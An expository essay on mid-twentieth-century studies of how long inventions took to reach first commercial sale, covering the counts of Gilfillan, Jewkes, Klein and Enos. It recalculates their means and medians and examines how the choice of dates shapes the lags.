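# How Long from Invention to First Sale? The Mid-Twentieth-Century Estimates

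## What the studies measured and why economists wanted it

The interval between invention and innovation is the number of years from an invention to its first commercial use. Economists began measuring it around 1960. They took well-known inventions such as nylon, radar and the zipper, looked up both dates for each, and averaged the intervals. Writers who cite the averages usually shorten them to "ten to fifteen years", and people still use that phrase when discussing how long a new technology, including artificial intelligence, takes to reach the market.

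The estimates of the time from invention to first sale come from four sources. John Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman published *The Sources of Invention* in 1958, a book of case histories from which later authors took dates. In *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry* (1962), the American economist John Enos dated nine processes for making gasoline from heavy oil and compared them with thirty-five inventions from many industries. Frank Lynn dated twenty innovations for a national commission on automation and divided each interval into two stages. Edwin Mansfield, another American economist, reviewed the earlier estimates in the late 1960s and added measurements of his own.

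### Invention, innovation and diffusion

The vocabulary comes from Joseph Schumpeter (1883–1950), an Austrian economist who joined the Harvard faculty in 1932. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (published in German in 1911 and in English in 1934) and again in *Business Cycles* (1939), Schumpeter distinguished the inventor, who conceives something new, from the innovator, who brings it into the economy. According to Ballandonne's summary, Schumpeter held that only innovations matter economically. An invention that is never used employs nobody and changes no prices. Diffusion is the spread of an innovation among firms or users after its first commercial use.

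*Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation* (Godin, 2013) traces the practice of arranging these stages in sequence to a dispute among anthropologists over whether similar customs in distant societies had arisen independently or spread between them. The anthropologists eventually compromised on the view that invention comes first and diffusion follows. Economists started drawing up such sequences only in the late 1940s and early 1950s.

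They never quite defined the middle term, "innovation". W. Rupert Maclaurin, an economic historian whose dates for radio and television Enos later borrowed, admitted that the word lacked a precise definition but kept it to stress the entrepreneur's part. Enos himself used it in two ways. He opens his paper by describing an innovation as a bundle of activities: somebody makes an invention and somebody recognizes it, then a firm raises capital, acquires a plant, hires managers and workers, develops markets and starts to produce and distribute. Failure at any point can delay or end this process, which lasts years. But calculating a lag requires a single date, so for his sample of thirty-five Enos used the first commercial application or sale. The counts of lags all depend on some such event, and this is what "innovation" normally means in this literature.

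An invention is harder to date than a first sale because there is no sales record. In *Inventive Activity*, Simon Kuznets (1962) defined technical inventions as "new combinations of existing knowledge in devices potentially useful in economic production". He required that they take more than average mental effort, which excluded the small improvements workers make every day. He also distinguished invention from scientific discovery, which can go unused for a long time before anyone builds a device based on it. He insisted that technical feasibility is "a far cry from economic usefulness", giving the example of a new device for making hairpins that works but costs more than the existing ones. The lag studies set out to measure, roughly, the years between a device first working and becoming economically useful.

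The whole course of a successful invention then looks like this:

| Stage | What happens | Name in this literature |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Someone thinks of the device, or makes the discovery behind it | No settled name; some authors start the clock here |
| Working model | A device performs the task, often with a patent to match | Invention, in the ordinary sense |
| Start of development | A firm commits money to a commercial version | End of Lynn's "incubation period" |
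| First sale | A customer buys the product, or a plant runs the process commercially | Innovation |
| Wide use | Other firms and users take it up | Diffusion |

The length of a lag depends heavily on the starting point, as jet propulsion shows. The sociologist S. Colum Gilfillan (1964), in *Invention and the Patent System*, dated the proposal to 1738, a model helicopter that flew by jet to 1842, the first manned jet airplane to 1939 or 1940, and practical use, by the British and German armed services, to 1944. The lag to practical use is therefore 206 years from the proposal, 102 from the model, and four or five from the first manned flight. All of these answers are valid, and authors who counted lags chose different starting points.

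The end point also leaves out later improvements. Enos split technological progress into an "alpha" phase, which runs from the invention through laboratory and pilot work to the first commercial plant, and a "beta" phase of later improvement through larger units, better operating skill and advances in other industries. The lag between invention and innovation covers only the alpha phase. In oil refining, Enos judged that improvements made after a process first went into use mattered as much as the original innovation by almost any measure except originality. A lag of twelve years therefore shows how long an invention took to reach its first sale, but not how long it took to become good or cheap, let alone common.

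### What prompted the counting

In the mid-1950s two economists, Moses Abramovitz and Robert Solow, independently compared the growth of American output with the growth of the labour and capital that produced it. They were building on two decades of measurement by Kuznets and his colleagues at the National Bureau of Economic Research, according to *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* (Rosenberg and Stern, 2012). The inputs accounted for only a small part of the growth. *The Economics of Invention* (Nelson, 1959) reports that Solow could attribute just 13 per cent of the rise in output per worker between 1910 and 1950 to additional capital equipment. Abramovitz called the unexplained remainder "a measure of our ignorance".

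Nelson warned against crediting all of the other 87 per cent to invention, because better labour and a better allocation of resources accounted for some of it. He also pointed out that capital and invention are hard to separate, since an invention usually has to go into new plant and equipment before it makes anyone more productive. If invention drives growth only after somebody has built and installed the new machine, economists who want to connect one decade's inventions with another decade's growth have to know roughly how long the wait is. Nelson's survey did not try to estimate this lag. It dealt with how inventions occur and left innovation aside.

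In the spring of 1960, many of the people working on such questions met at a conference at the University of Minnesota. Their papers came out two years later as *The Rate and Direction of Inventive Activity*. In his introduction, Nelson (1962) named four sources of the new interest: the growth puzzle, the cold war's dependence on military research, a shift among economists towards studying competition through new products instead of prices, and the statistics on research spending that the young National Science Foundation had begun to publish. Lerner and Stern (2012), in their introduction to *The Rate and Direction of Inventive Activity Revisited*, single out the alarm over the Soviet satellite Sputnik, which made Americans ask how scientific insights turn into working weapons and spacecraft.

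The 1960 conference was mostly about inventing. Nelson described it as deliberately narrower than a 1951 meeting at Princeton, which had also covered innovation and diffusion. One of the case studies was Enos's paper on oil refining, which followed inventions to the first commercial plant. Gilfillan and Mansfield appear as commentators on other papers in the contents list of the National Bureau of Economic Research's *The Rate and Direction of Inventive Activity* (1962), so the book includes three of the people who counted lags.

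Lynn's study had a different origin. In the early 1960s many Americans feared that automation would destroy jobs faster than the economy could create new ones, and in 1964 Congress set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to study the problem. In 1966 the commission defined technological change broadly, to include new methods of production, new designs, and new products and services (quoted in Godin 2015, *Technological Change*). For such a body, the lag has a practical meaning that it lacks in growth accounting, because it is the warning time before an invention can displace workers. If a typical invention takes fifteen years to reach the market, the machines that will displace workers in the next few years already exist somewhere, and a government can look for them. It cannot count on this if the lag is short or shrinking.

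The American sociologist William F. Ogburn had already made this argument in 1937, in a federal report on technological trends, where he wrote that the lag between first development and full use was slow enough "to permit time for study and planning". Ogburn is best known for the idea of "cultural lag", the failure of laws, families and other institutions to keep up with changes in material technology. Godin (2010), in *Innovation Without the Word*, argues that this idea was in the background when later authors, including Enos, Lynn and Mansfield, measured the time between invention and first use. The influence is plausible, although Ogburn's lag was a delay in society's adjustment to a technology, whereas the economists measured the time until the technology went on sale.

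### Mean, median and skew

A phrase like "ten to fifteen years" reduces a list of cases to a single figure, which can be calculated in more than one way. Suppose five inventions had lags of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. The mean, the sum divided by the number of cases, is 40 ÷ 5 = 8. The median, the middle value when the cases are in order, is also 8. If the slowest invention had taken 72 years instead of 12, the median would still be 8, but the mean would be 100 ÷ 5 = 20, which is at least ten years away from every lag in the list.

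A list like the altered one is skewed, meaning its values trail off much further on one side than on the other. Lags tend to be skewed to the long side because they cannot be shorter than zero but can last a century. In Enos's list of thirty-five, the fluorescent lamp alone, at 79 years, raises the mean from 11.6 years to 13.6. The median is therefore a better guide to the lag of a typical invention. The mean is still useful because the very slow cases really happened, but it should always be reported with the median.

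Some authors use a geometric mean as a compromise. For five cases, this is the fifth root of the product of the five lags. For the altered list it is about 10.7 years, so the 72-year case still raises the average, but by much less.

### Gilfillan's earlier counts

Gilfillan had been collecting dates long before the economists took an interest. In 1933 he and Ogburn reported that inventions took between two years and several hundred to go from origin to being ready for commerce, with a median of 33 years. His 1964 study for a committee of Congress brought together four lists he had compiled over the years.

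For one of them he took 19 inventions of the quarter-century before 1913 that readers of *Scientific American* had voted among the most useful. The geometric means were 176 years from the first thought of the invention to a working machine or patent, 24 more to practical use, 14 more to commercial success and 12 more to important use. He thought the 176-year figure was very unreliable and relied on the other stages, which add up to 50 years.

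Another list covered the 75 most important inventions that came to prominence between 1900 and 1930. The median time from working model or patent to commercial success was 33 years, the same figure Gilfillan had published with Ogburn. He compared this with the 24 years from the readers' list, but the two aren't comparable because the 24 years run only to practical use. Adding the next stage gives about 38 years. For a list of marine inventions, the median from first plan to commercial success afloat was 90 years.

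The development times in the largest list, of 209 nonmilitary inventions, are skewed. For inventions begun before 1900, the median time from first serious work to commercial success was 37 years. The mean was 117 years, even after Gilfillan lowered it by adding nine centuries to every ancient date to remove what he regarded as the stagnant medieval period.

Overall, he estimated roughly 40 years from serious work to commercial success and another ten to important use. That is about three times the economists' summary, and much of the difference comes from what he chose to count. Commercial success comes later than a first sale, and his inventions were, in his words, "by no means average inventions, but the best". They were fundamental departures, like television and the helicopter, that needed many further inventions to make them practical. He was also arguing that a 17-year patent runs out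 before it can reward the pioneers of such inventions, and he used the long lags as evidence. But he was candid about the quality of the data and claimed no accuracy for it.

One of Gilfillan's figures does fall near the later range. The mean was only 9½ years for inventions on the list of 209 that reached the market after 1900. He allowed that modern conditions might have sped up development, but he attributed most of the drop to how he had built the list, which included only inventions whose social importance people had recognized by 1935. An invention begun in 1905 that needed forty years to succeed could not have been on it.

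## The case histories of Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman, and the chemical lags counted from them

Gilfillan compiled his own dates, but several later authors relied on *The Sources of Invention*, a book about a different question. Jewkes, professor of economic organization at Oxford, and his co-authors Sawers and Stillerman wanted to know whether important inventions come from people working on their own or from the research laboratories of large companies, so they wrote a short history of each invention in their sample.

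### What the book was for

In the 1950s many writers on technology thought the lone inventor was disappearing. They believed that nineteenth-century inventors knew little science and worked by hunch, whereas modern firms put scientists into well-equipped laboratories and produced inventions more or less by design. Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman (1969), in *Modern Views on Invention*, a chapter of the second edition, complained that most of these writers treated past experience as "largely irrelevant", and wanted to check their opinion against actual cases.

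Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman picked inventions that, in their own judgement, were "a fair cross-section" of fifty years of technical progress. They then traced what individuals, firms of various sizes, universities and other institutions had contributed to each. Jewkes summarized the work in a bank's review in January 1958, and the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), an American free-market think tank, reprinted his article that year as *The Sources of Invention*.

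The article lists 61 cases, from acrylic fibres to the zip fastener. Some are single products, such as the ball-point pen, but radio, television, rockets and "modern artificial lighting" each count as one case too. Radio has no single date of invention, so anyone counting lags has to drop such cases or break them up. The histories are short. Judging by the page numbers Enos cites, they filled about 150 pages of the first edition, or two to three pages each.

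Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman concluded that more than half of the inventions came from individuals. Two musicians laid the groundwork for Kodachrome colour film, and a watch repairer invented the self-winding wristwatch. Their definition of "individual" was generous, since it included university scientists because they chose their own work. Large firms developed nylon and the transistor, among others, and some inventions had too many contributors to classify. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard used the same cases to argue against government direction of research in the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*.

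Patent counts partly support Jewkes. Hintz, in *Independent Inventors in an Era of Burgeoning R&D*, found that individuals received more American patents than companies did until the early 1930s, and nearly half of all patents through the 1950s. But *Inventing modern invention* (2024), using records of 1.6 million American patents, dates the turning point to the early 1920s, when teams of engineers rapidly began to replace craftsmen. Both findings could be right, because laboratories could have been gaining on individuals for decades before overtaking them. The Jewkes sample covers the years before and after the change, so an average lag calculated from it mixes the two periods.

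Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman confined themselves to invention and left out development, the later work of improving and exploiting the original discovery. They admitted that the two merge. According to L. Edward Klein, in *From Invention to Commercialization* (1977), Jewkes compared drawing too sharp a line between them to deciding whether twilight is night or day. The focus on invention is awkward for anyone counting lags, because a lag ends with a first sale or a first profit, which falls in the period they chose not to study.

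Jewkes's summary contains no average lag. It mentions delays only in passing, noting for example that large-scale production of the zip fastener began "many years later" and that companies took an interest in magnetic recording long after its invention. Others calculated the averages. Enos took 23 of his 35 inventions from the book, and Alfred Brown used it for a 1973 article in the journal *Chemtech*. Klein then built on Brown's article.

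### Freon, DDT and silicones

Freon, a refrigerant gas, has one of the shortest lags among the cases in the book. Enos dated the invention to 1930 and the first sale to 1931. Charles Kettering of General Motors wanted a safer gas for the company's Frigidaire refrigerators and, according to an EBSCO reference article, had the problem put to the engineer Thomas Midgley in early 1930. Kettering recalled in a radio talk, *Twice in a Lifetime*, that the specification came first, requiring a gas that would not burn, poison or irritate and should not be expensive. Midgley's chemists searched published data, and an incorrect boiling point led them to consider fluorine compounds. General Motors and DuPont set up a joint company to sell Freon. Within five years, according to the magazine Invention & Technology, refrigerator makers using Freon had sold more than eight million machines.

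General Motors already made the refrigerators and knew what it needed before anyone had found the compound. This probably explains much of the speed. An inventor without a company has to look for a backer after making the invention, and the search adds to the lag.

Enos and Klein both list a three-year lag for DDT, from 1939 to 1942. Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman (1969) explain in their chapter *DDT* that chemists at J. R. Geigy, a Swiss dye company, discovered the compound's power to kill insects in 1939. Geigy had by then spent about twenty years looking for a substance to protect cloth from moths. According to a later FEE essay, Paul Müller, the chemist who made the discovery, worked for four years and had 349 failed experiments.

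Neither date is certain. Kinkela writes in *DDT & the American Century* that Geigy began marketing a louse powder and an agricultural spray containing DDT in 1940, which would make the lag one year. The Nobel Prize website's page *Paul Müller* dates the discovery to 1942. Landon notes in an article for Swissinfo that the chemist Othmar Zeidler first made the compound much earlier, in 1874. Zeidler did not know that it killed insects. If the invention is dated to 1874, the lag to the 1942 date is 68 years.

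Silicones took 39 years by Klein's dates, from 1904 to 1943, the longest lag in his chemical table. They are synthetic compounds built on alternating atoms of silicon and oxygen. Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman (1969) explain that industry came to value them because silicone oils, greases and rubbers keep their properties over a far wider range of temperatures than other organic materials, and because they repel water and insulate well against electricity. They were first used as a varnish to bind glass-fibre insulation.

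Frederic Kipping, a British university scientist, had made silicones decades earlier, and Jewkes credits scientists at an American company with first realizing they were useful. According to the chemical company Dow's own history, James Franklin Hyde's team at Corning Glass Works developed silicone resins in the 1930s, and in 1942 Dow and Corning agreed to form Dow Corning, a joint venture to manufacture silicones. Counted from Hyde's resins instead of Kipping's compounds, the lag to 1943 is at most thirteen years.

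The 3 years for DDT and the 39 for silicones therefore measure different things. Klein counts from when a chemist first made silicones, but from when a chemist discovered what DDT was good for. In both cases, an academic chemist made the substance, an industrial laboratory found a use for it decades later, and it reached the market within a few years of that discovery.

### Klein's count of twenty chemical inventions

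Klein was director of licensing at Monsanto, the American chemical company. He wanted to support the management writer James Bright's proposition that the full process of innovation usually takes more than ten years and that 25 years is not uncommon. Bright divided the process into eight stages, from a scientific suggestion or the recognition of a need to the spread of the innovation into other uses. Klein's interval begins with the initial idea, at about the time inventors generally apply for patents. It ends at the seventh stage, in the first year when a product's gross profit covers that year's expenses.

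This is a late end point. Klein's example is the Xerox copier. Chester Carlson started work in 1934, and the invention did not break even on an annual basis until 1955–57. In 1955 it was sold for making printing plates, and the office copier Carlson had in mind took another five years.

For his chemical table, Klein combined Brown's data with dates from the Jewkes histories. The table is arranged here from the shortest interval to the longest:

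| Innovation | Invention | Commercial success | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crease-resistant fabrics | 1929 | 1932 | 3 |
| DDT | 1939 | 1942 | 3 |
| Bakelite | 1909 | 1913 | 4 |
| Insulin | 1920 | 1925 | 5 |
| Streptomycin | 1939 | 1944 | 5 |
| Methyl methacrylate polymers (Plexiglas) | 1930 | 1936 | 6 |
| Orlon fibre | 1942 | 1948 | 6 |
| Teflon | 1939 | 1945 | 6 |
| Hardening of liquid fats | 1902 | 1909 | 7 |
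| Neoprene | 1925 | 1932 | 7 |
| Tetraethyl lead | 1921 | 1930 | 9 |
| Nylon | 1928 | 1939 | 11 |
| Polyethylene | 1933 | 1944 | 11 |
| Catalytic cracking | 1925–30 | 1941 | 11+ |
| Cellophane | 1912 | 1924 | 12 |
| Kodachrome film | 1923 | 1935 | 12 |
| Polyester fibre | 1941 | 1953 | 12 |
| Penicillin | 1928 | 1944 | 16 |
| Synthetic detergents | 1913 | 1930 | 17 |
| Silicones | 1904 | 1943 | 39 |

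Klein gives no average for these cases. If catalytic cracking is counted as 11 years, the 20 intervals add up to 202 years, so the mean is 10.1 years. The tenth and eleventh values are 7 and 9, so the median is 8. Silicones account for much of the gap between the mean and the median, and without them the mean is 8.6.

Klein writes that fewer than half of the twenty took under ten years, but his own table shows eleven that did. He may have been repeating a count that Brown had made with slightly different dates. The table gives little support to Bright's proposition, since nine of the twenty took more than ten years and only silicones took as long as a quarter of a century. The proposition has more support outside chemistry, where Brown found that a majority of 27 electrical and mechanical innovations had taken more than ten years.

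A defensible change to how Klein dated one of his twenty cases can put the mean near the top of the "ten to fifteen years" range or below the bottom of it. If he had dated DDT from Zeidler's synthesis, as he dated silicones from Kipping's, the mean would be 13.4 years and the median 10. If he had instead dated silicones from Hyde's work, the mean would be 8.8 at most and the median would stay at 8.

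The choice of cases matters too, though less. Klein left out Freon, which is on the Jewkes list and is as much a chemical invention as DDT. Adding Freon, with Enos's lag of one year, lowers the mean lag to 9.7 years and the median to 7.

The third column also probably does not give the year when each product broke even. Klein says that he estimated some of these years from "the general flow of events", because the histories did not always report when a product became profitable. Seven of his cases are also among Enos's thirty-five, and in six of them Klein's year of commercial success is the year Enos gives for the first commercial application or sale. Six new products are unlikely to have all broken even in their first year, so for these cases at least, the table seems to measure the time to first sale. This makes it easier to compare with other counts, but it is not the interval Klein defined.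 Two authors can also agree on a lag by accident. A table in the teaching text *How Is Science Done?* gives cellophane 12 years, as Klein does, but it counts from 1900 to 1912, and Klein's interval begins in 1912.

The table allows a rough test of whether the individual inventors who interested Jewkes took longer to reach the market than firms did. His article assigns twelve of the twenty cases fairly clearly to one or the other. The four from individuals (Bakelite, catalytic cracking, the hardening of fats and Kodachrome) took a mean of 8.5 years, and the eight from firms took 7.6. With so few cases, a difference of about a year is no evidence either way.

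Klein's main conclusion was that lags were not getting shorter, contrary to the popular belief that technical progress was accelerating. He based this mainly on nine other cases from a study by the research institute Battelle. In his chemical table, however, the median lag falls from 10.5 years for the eight inventions dated before 1925 to 6.5 years for the twelve from 1925 onwards. This isn't good evidence of acceleration, because nearly all the inventions in the table were already on the Jewkes list in 1958, so later inventions that were slow to reach the market are missing. Gilfillan's list of 209 has the same defect.

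### Monsanto's projects and the case for patents

Klein also obtained dates for seven projects from his employer, measured from first conception to commercial success:

| Monsanto project | Conception | Commercial success | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstroTurf door mats | 1965 | 1971 | 6 |
| Skydrol hydraulic fluid | 1948 | 1955 | 7 |
| Early grass-specific herbicides | 1950 | 1960 | 10 |
| AstroTurf stadium surfaces | 1963 | 1973 | 10 |
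| Cerex non-woven fabric | 1963 | 1973 | 10 |
| Acrilan acrylic fibre | 1943 | 1962 | 19 |
| Polyelectrolytes | 1943 | 1965 | 22 |

The mean is 84 ÷ 7 = 12 years, as Klein reports, and the median is 10. Monsanto knew when its own products became profitable, so these end dates probably follow his definition more closely than those in the chemical table. Baseball teams were already playing on AstroTurf, the stadium surface, in the Houston Astrodome in 1966, three years after Klein's date of invention and seven years before his date of commercial success. The Monsanto mean is therefore not comparable with averages that run to a first sale. Klein does not explain how the company chose the seven projects. All of them succeeded, and two are versions of the same product.

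Government approval took up some of the time. Klein cites an industry study of farm chemicals that the Environmental Protection Agency registered in 1974–75. On average, registration came 97 months after discovery, and 42 of those months fell between the first application for an experimental registration and full approval. Geigy had put DDT on sale within about a year of discovering that it killed insects. The approval process alone thus took longer than DDT had needed to reach the market, which is one reason to be cautious about applying lags from the 1930s and 1940s to later products.

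Klein says he collected the figures so that people could judge national policy on the length of patents. He argues that patents protect the firm that pays for development as well as rewarding the inventor, and that shortening or abolishing them would remove an important incentive. Long lags help this argument, as they had helped Gilfillan's, because they use up part of the 17-year patent. The term then ran from the date of issue, so an inventor who applied at the time of the invention would have at least five years of protection left after a 12-year lag and at least nine after an 8-year lag.

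His position at Monsanto is no reason to reject the dates, most of which anyone can compare with other histories, but it does matter where he had a choice. He ended the interval at break-even and limited the argument to "radical" innovations, and both choices tend to lengthen the lag. Even so, the median in his chemical table is 8 years, two years less than the minimum he and Bright considered usual.

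## Enos's nine oil-cracking processes

Enos had studied oil refining at first hand, whereas Klein took his chemical dates from short histories by other people. Enos's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was a history of cracking, the splitting of heavy oil molecules into lighter ones to make gasoline. For the 1962 paper, he started from nine processes that refiners had used successfully and worked back to the inventions behind them.

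### From Burton's stills to the gas lift

Crude oil is a mixture of hydrocarbons, molecules made of carbon and hydrogen, and refiners separate them by boiling point. Gasoline molecules have roughly 4 to 12 carbon atoms. Simple distillation turns only about 20 per cent of a barrel into gasoline, which mattered little while the industry lived on kerosene for lamps but became a serious limit once Ford and his competitors were mass-producing cars. Cracking makes extra gasoline from the heavier part of the barrel. In one reaction, two molecules of tetradecane, which is in the kerosene range, break apart and recombine as one molecule of octane (gasoline) and one of eicosane (fuel oil):

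2 C₁₄H₃₀ → C₈H₁₈ + C₂₀H₄₂

Enos explains that refiners were using cracking to make kerosene in the 1860s. In 1889 the chemists J. Dewar and B. Redwood patented a way of cracking oil under pressure, which yielded gasoline instead.

William Burton, a chemist who had become a manager at Standard Oil of Indiana, began working on the problem in about 1909 with Robert Humphreys, who ran the laboratory at the company's largest refinery. According to *Burton, Houdry, and Oil Refining* (2002), they tried heat alone, then aluminium chloride, and left high pressure until last because hot oil under pressure could explode. At about 750 degrees Fahrenheit and five times atmospheric pressure, they got another 20 per cent of gasoline out of each barrel. Standard Oil's headquarters in New York refused Burton the million dollars he wanted for full-size stills. After the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil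 in 1911, the newly independent Indiana company backed him, and production began in January 1913.

Workers had to shut down Burton's stills every day or two to clean out the carbon. Four continuous processes came into use between 1920 and 1922: Holmes-Manley, Dubbs, Tube and Tank, and Cross. The inventions behind them were so similar that Enos doubted whether all four inventors could have obtained patents under the stricter standards of his day.

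All of these processes relied on heat and pressure. Eugene Houdry, a French mechanical engineer who raced cars, wanted better gasoline and looked for a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. He tried hundreds, and in 1927 found that compounds of silicon and aluminium worked. Carbon soon coated the catalyst, so Houdry used air to burn the carbon off. Each vessel in his process alternated between cracking oil and cleaning its catalyst.

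The first commercial Houdry unit started in 1936. Standard Oil of New Jersey, later Exxon, led a group of firms that wanted catalytic cracking without infringing Houdry's patents. Their Fluid process used a catalyst ground to a fine powder, which flows like a liquid when gas passes through it. The powder could circulate between one vessel that cracked the oil and another that burned off the carbon, so neither had to stop. Socony-Vacuum, later Mobil, also achieved continuous operation, using larger pellets in its Thermofor Catalytic Cracking (T.C.C.) process. At first a chain of buckets lifted the pellets, and from 1950 gas blew them up a pipe.

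### How the starting date decides the lag

Enos matched each process with the one or two inventions that he thought had first revealed its general idea. His table lists nine processes and eleven inventions, because Burton and Dubbs have two each:

| Process | Invention | Date of invention | First commercial operation | Interval (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burton | Distilling hydrocarbons with heat and pressure | 1889 | 1913 | 24 |
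| Burton | Distilling gas oil with heat and pressure | 1910 | 1913 | 3 |
| Holmes-Manley | Continuous cracking | 1909 | 1920 | 11 |
| Dubbs | Continuous cracking | 1909 | 1922 | 13 |
| Dubbs | "Clean circulation" | 1919 | 1922 | 3 |
| Tube and Tank | Continuous cracking | 1909 | 1922 | 13 |
| Cross | Continuous cracking of gas oil | 1915 | 1920 | 5 |
| Houdry | Catalytic cracking of gas oil and regeneration of the catalyst | 1927 | 1936 | 9 |
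| Fluid | Fluidized bed of catalyst | 1929 | 1942 | 13 |
| T.C.C. (elevator) | Moving bed of catalyst | 1936 | 1944 | 8 |
| T.C.C. and Houdriflow (gas lift) | Gas lift for catalyst pellets | 1937 | 1950 | 13 |

Gas oil is the part of crude oil that boils between kerosene and heavy fuel oil. Enos warned that tracing an innovation to a single source is difficult if not impossible, and called his selection "quite arbitrary" and the accuracy of the data "questionable".

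The two Burton rows show how much the lag depends on the starting date chosen. Burton's process took 24 years to reach commercial use if it began with Dewar and Redwood's patent, but only three if it began when Burton and Humphreys specified gas oil and designed the apparatus. Burton did not apply for his own patent until July 1912, so dating inventions by the innovator's patent application would give a lag of about six months.

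The Fluid process has at least five possible starting dates:

| Event | Year | Years to first commercial operation in 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| W. W. Odell, a consultant, applies for a patent on the fluidized bed | 1929 | 13 |
| R. K. Stratford, at an affiliate of Standard Oil of New Jersey, finds that fine waste clay has catalytic effects | 1934 | 8 |
| A renewed application extends Odell's patent to catalytic cracking | 1936 | 6 |
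| The main development work begins | 1938 | 4 |
| The board of Standard Oil of New Jersey approves the first plant | 1940 | 2 |

Enos used 1929 for his table, although his text also gives the 1936 application and puts most of the development work in 1938–42. But Odell's patent may have contributed little to the process. In their history *Innovative Improvements Highlight FCC's Past and Future* (1990), the Mobil engineers Avidan, Edwards and Owen say that Standard Oil of New Jersey's purchase of the patent was unconnected with its development of fine-powder cracking. They point out that Odell knew only coarse solids, which behave differently, and they regard Stratford's discovery as the key one. An abstract of the patent, Odell's *Effecting Chemical Reactions Such as Heat Treatments of Hydrocarbons, Oil Shale* (1934), describes gas flowing up through granular catalyst until the catalyst looks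 like a boiling liquid. Its example is a reaction between methane and steam, which is unrelated to making gasoline.

Mobil was a competitor of Standard Oil of New Jersey, but its engineers had no obvious reason to play down an outside consultant's part. If they are right, the 13-year lag begins with a patent that the developers bought but did not need for their design, and six or eight years is a better estimate of how long the idea took to reach the market. Enos seems to have moved towards a later date for the invention. His book *Technical Progress and Profits* has a chapter on the Fluid innovation headed 1938 to 1942.

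The Tube and Tank process has the same problem. Carleton Ellis, an independent inventor, applied for patents on continuous cracking in 1909, and Enos counts from that year. But Enos reports that Standard Oil of New Jersey bought those patents to protect a process its own staff had already largely developed. The 13 years therefore run from Ellis's idea to the company's plant, even though the company may have worked out much of the process without him.

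The end dates are also uncertain, usually by about a year. The Houdry unit of April 1936 was a converted Cross cracker whose operators changed the valves by hand. The North American Catalysis Society's *Cracking of crude petroleum to gasoline* dates the first full-scale unit to 1937, at Sun Oil's Marcus Hook refinery. Avidan and his co-authors date the first large T.C.C. unit to 1943, a year earlier than Enos does. The widest disagreement is over catalytic cracking as a whole. Klein dated its commercial success to 1941, five years after Enos's first Houdry unit.

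### What filled the years

Houdry's nine years are among the best documented. He had a working catalyst in 1927 but could not raise money in France. Representatives of the Vacuum Oil Company, an American refiner, visited his laboratory in 1928, and another visit in 1930 led to an agreement to bring his apparatus to the United States. Vacuum set aside $100,000 to develop the process if it ran successfully for 15 days. It did, and the two sides formed the Houdry Process Company in 1931, so finding a partner had taken about four years.

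The engineering took five more years. The hardest problem was controlling the temperature while burning carbon off the catalyst. Money also ran short. Vacuum had merged into Socony-Vacuum, whose profits fell from over $41 million in 1930 to less than half a million in 1931, and Houdry needed a second backer. Sun Oil joined in 1933.

The Fluid developers had money from the start. Reichle (1992) reports in *Fluid Catalytic Cracking Hits 50 Year Mark on the Run* that four companies formed a research group in October 1938 and that others soon joined. In its pilot plant at Baton Rouge, Standard Oil of New Jersey first moved the catalyst powder with a mechanical screw pump, which made it clump and lose activity. In April 1940 the engineers tried letting the powder build up pressure in a tall vertical pipe, called a standpipe, and blowing in air to move it. The board approved a commercial plant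 in May, before the engineers had finished testing the idea. Construction started that September, and the plant began cracking oil on 25 May 1942.

That speed was expensive. Enos estimated that the Fluid innovation cost at least $30 million, about half the total for the eight processes whose costs he could estimate. He put the Cross process at $500,000. Reichle counts five million hours of research, development and engineering. The work was also urgent, because war was approaching and the Allies needed high-octane aviation fuel and raw material for synthetic rubber. The four-year lag is therefore weak evidence of how fast an ordinary company could have developed the same process.

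For the gas lift, by contrast, most of the 13 years passed before the final design work started. Enos dates the idea to 1937, but Socony-Vacuum's engineers did not design their version until 1948–50, and the first unit ran in October 1950.

### Recalculating the averages

Enos calculated his statistics twice, once for all eleven inventions and once for the nine processes. The nine-process figures evidently count Burton and Dubbs from their earlier inventions. His printed results do not agree with the intervals in his own table. The standard deviation below measures how far the lags typically lie from their mean:

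| Sample | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven inventions, as printed | 11.0 | 11 | 4.6 |
| Eleven inventions, recalculated | 10.5 | 11 | 6.0 |
| Nine processes, as printed | 12.8 | 13 | 3.0 |
| Nine processes, recalculated | 12.1 | 13 | 5.3 |

The eleven intervals total 115 years, for a mean of 10.5. The nine total 109 years, for a mean of 12.1. The recalculated standard deviations use the usual sample formula, which divides by one less than the number of cases. Dividing by the full number gives 5.7 and 5.0, still well above the printed figures.

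Scanning errors in the surviving copies cannot explain the difference, because a misread digit would make an interval disagree with the dates beside it, and the intervals all agree. Both printed means would be correct if the totals were six years higher, at 121 and 115. Enos may therefore have revised one of the dates after calculating the means, but nothing in the paper confirms this.

Revising one date would not account for the standard deviations. Nine lags with a mean of 12.8 years cannot have a standard deviation as low as 3.0 if one of them is Burton's 24. The other eight lags give 3.0, so Enos may have omitted Burton's by accident. But the same omission from the larger sample gives 4.2, and he printed 4.6. When he compared oil refining with his thirty-five inventions from many industries, he also mistakenly gave the standard deviation for refining as 13.6 years, which is the mean for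 the thirty-five inventions.

The errors in the means are too small to matter much. The errors in the standard deviations matter more, because Enos's figure of 3.0 years makes the lags look far more uniform than they were. With a mean of 12.8 years and a standard deviation of 3.0, a reader would expect most cracking processes to take between 10 and 16 years, but only five of the nine did.

Even the corrected mean depends on which dates in Enos's paper are counted as the inventions. Counting the Burton and Dubbs processes from their later inventions lowers the mean for the nine processes from 12.1 years to 8.7, and the median from 13 to 9. Counting the Fluid process from 1938 as well lowers the mean to 7.7 and the median to 8.

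### Why Enos expected a bell curve

Enos also wanted to know whether lags follow a pattern. He divided innovation into many activities, from raising capital to developing markets. If these follow one another, and each takes a random amount of time that doesn't depend on the others, the lag is the sum of many independent random numbers.

Sums of this kind tend to follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve, if they have enough independent terms and no single term dominates. This is the central limit theorem, and it holds for almost any starting distribution. For example, a single die is equally likely to show any number from 1 to 6, but the total of twenty dice usually falls near 70, and totals far above or below are rare. Enos concluded that lags should be normally distributed too. If so, the mean and median would be nearly equal, and extremely long lags would be very rare.

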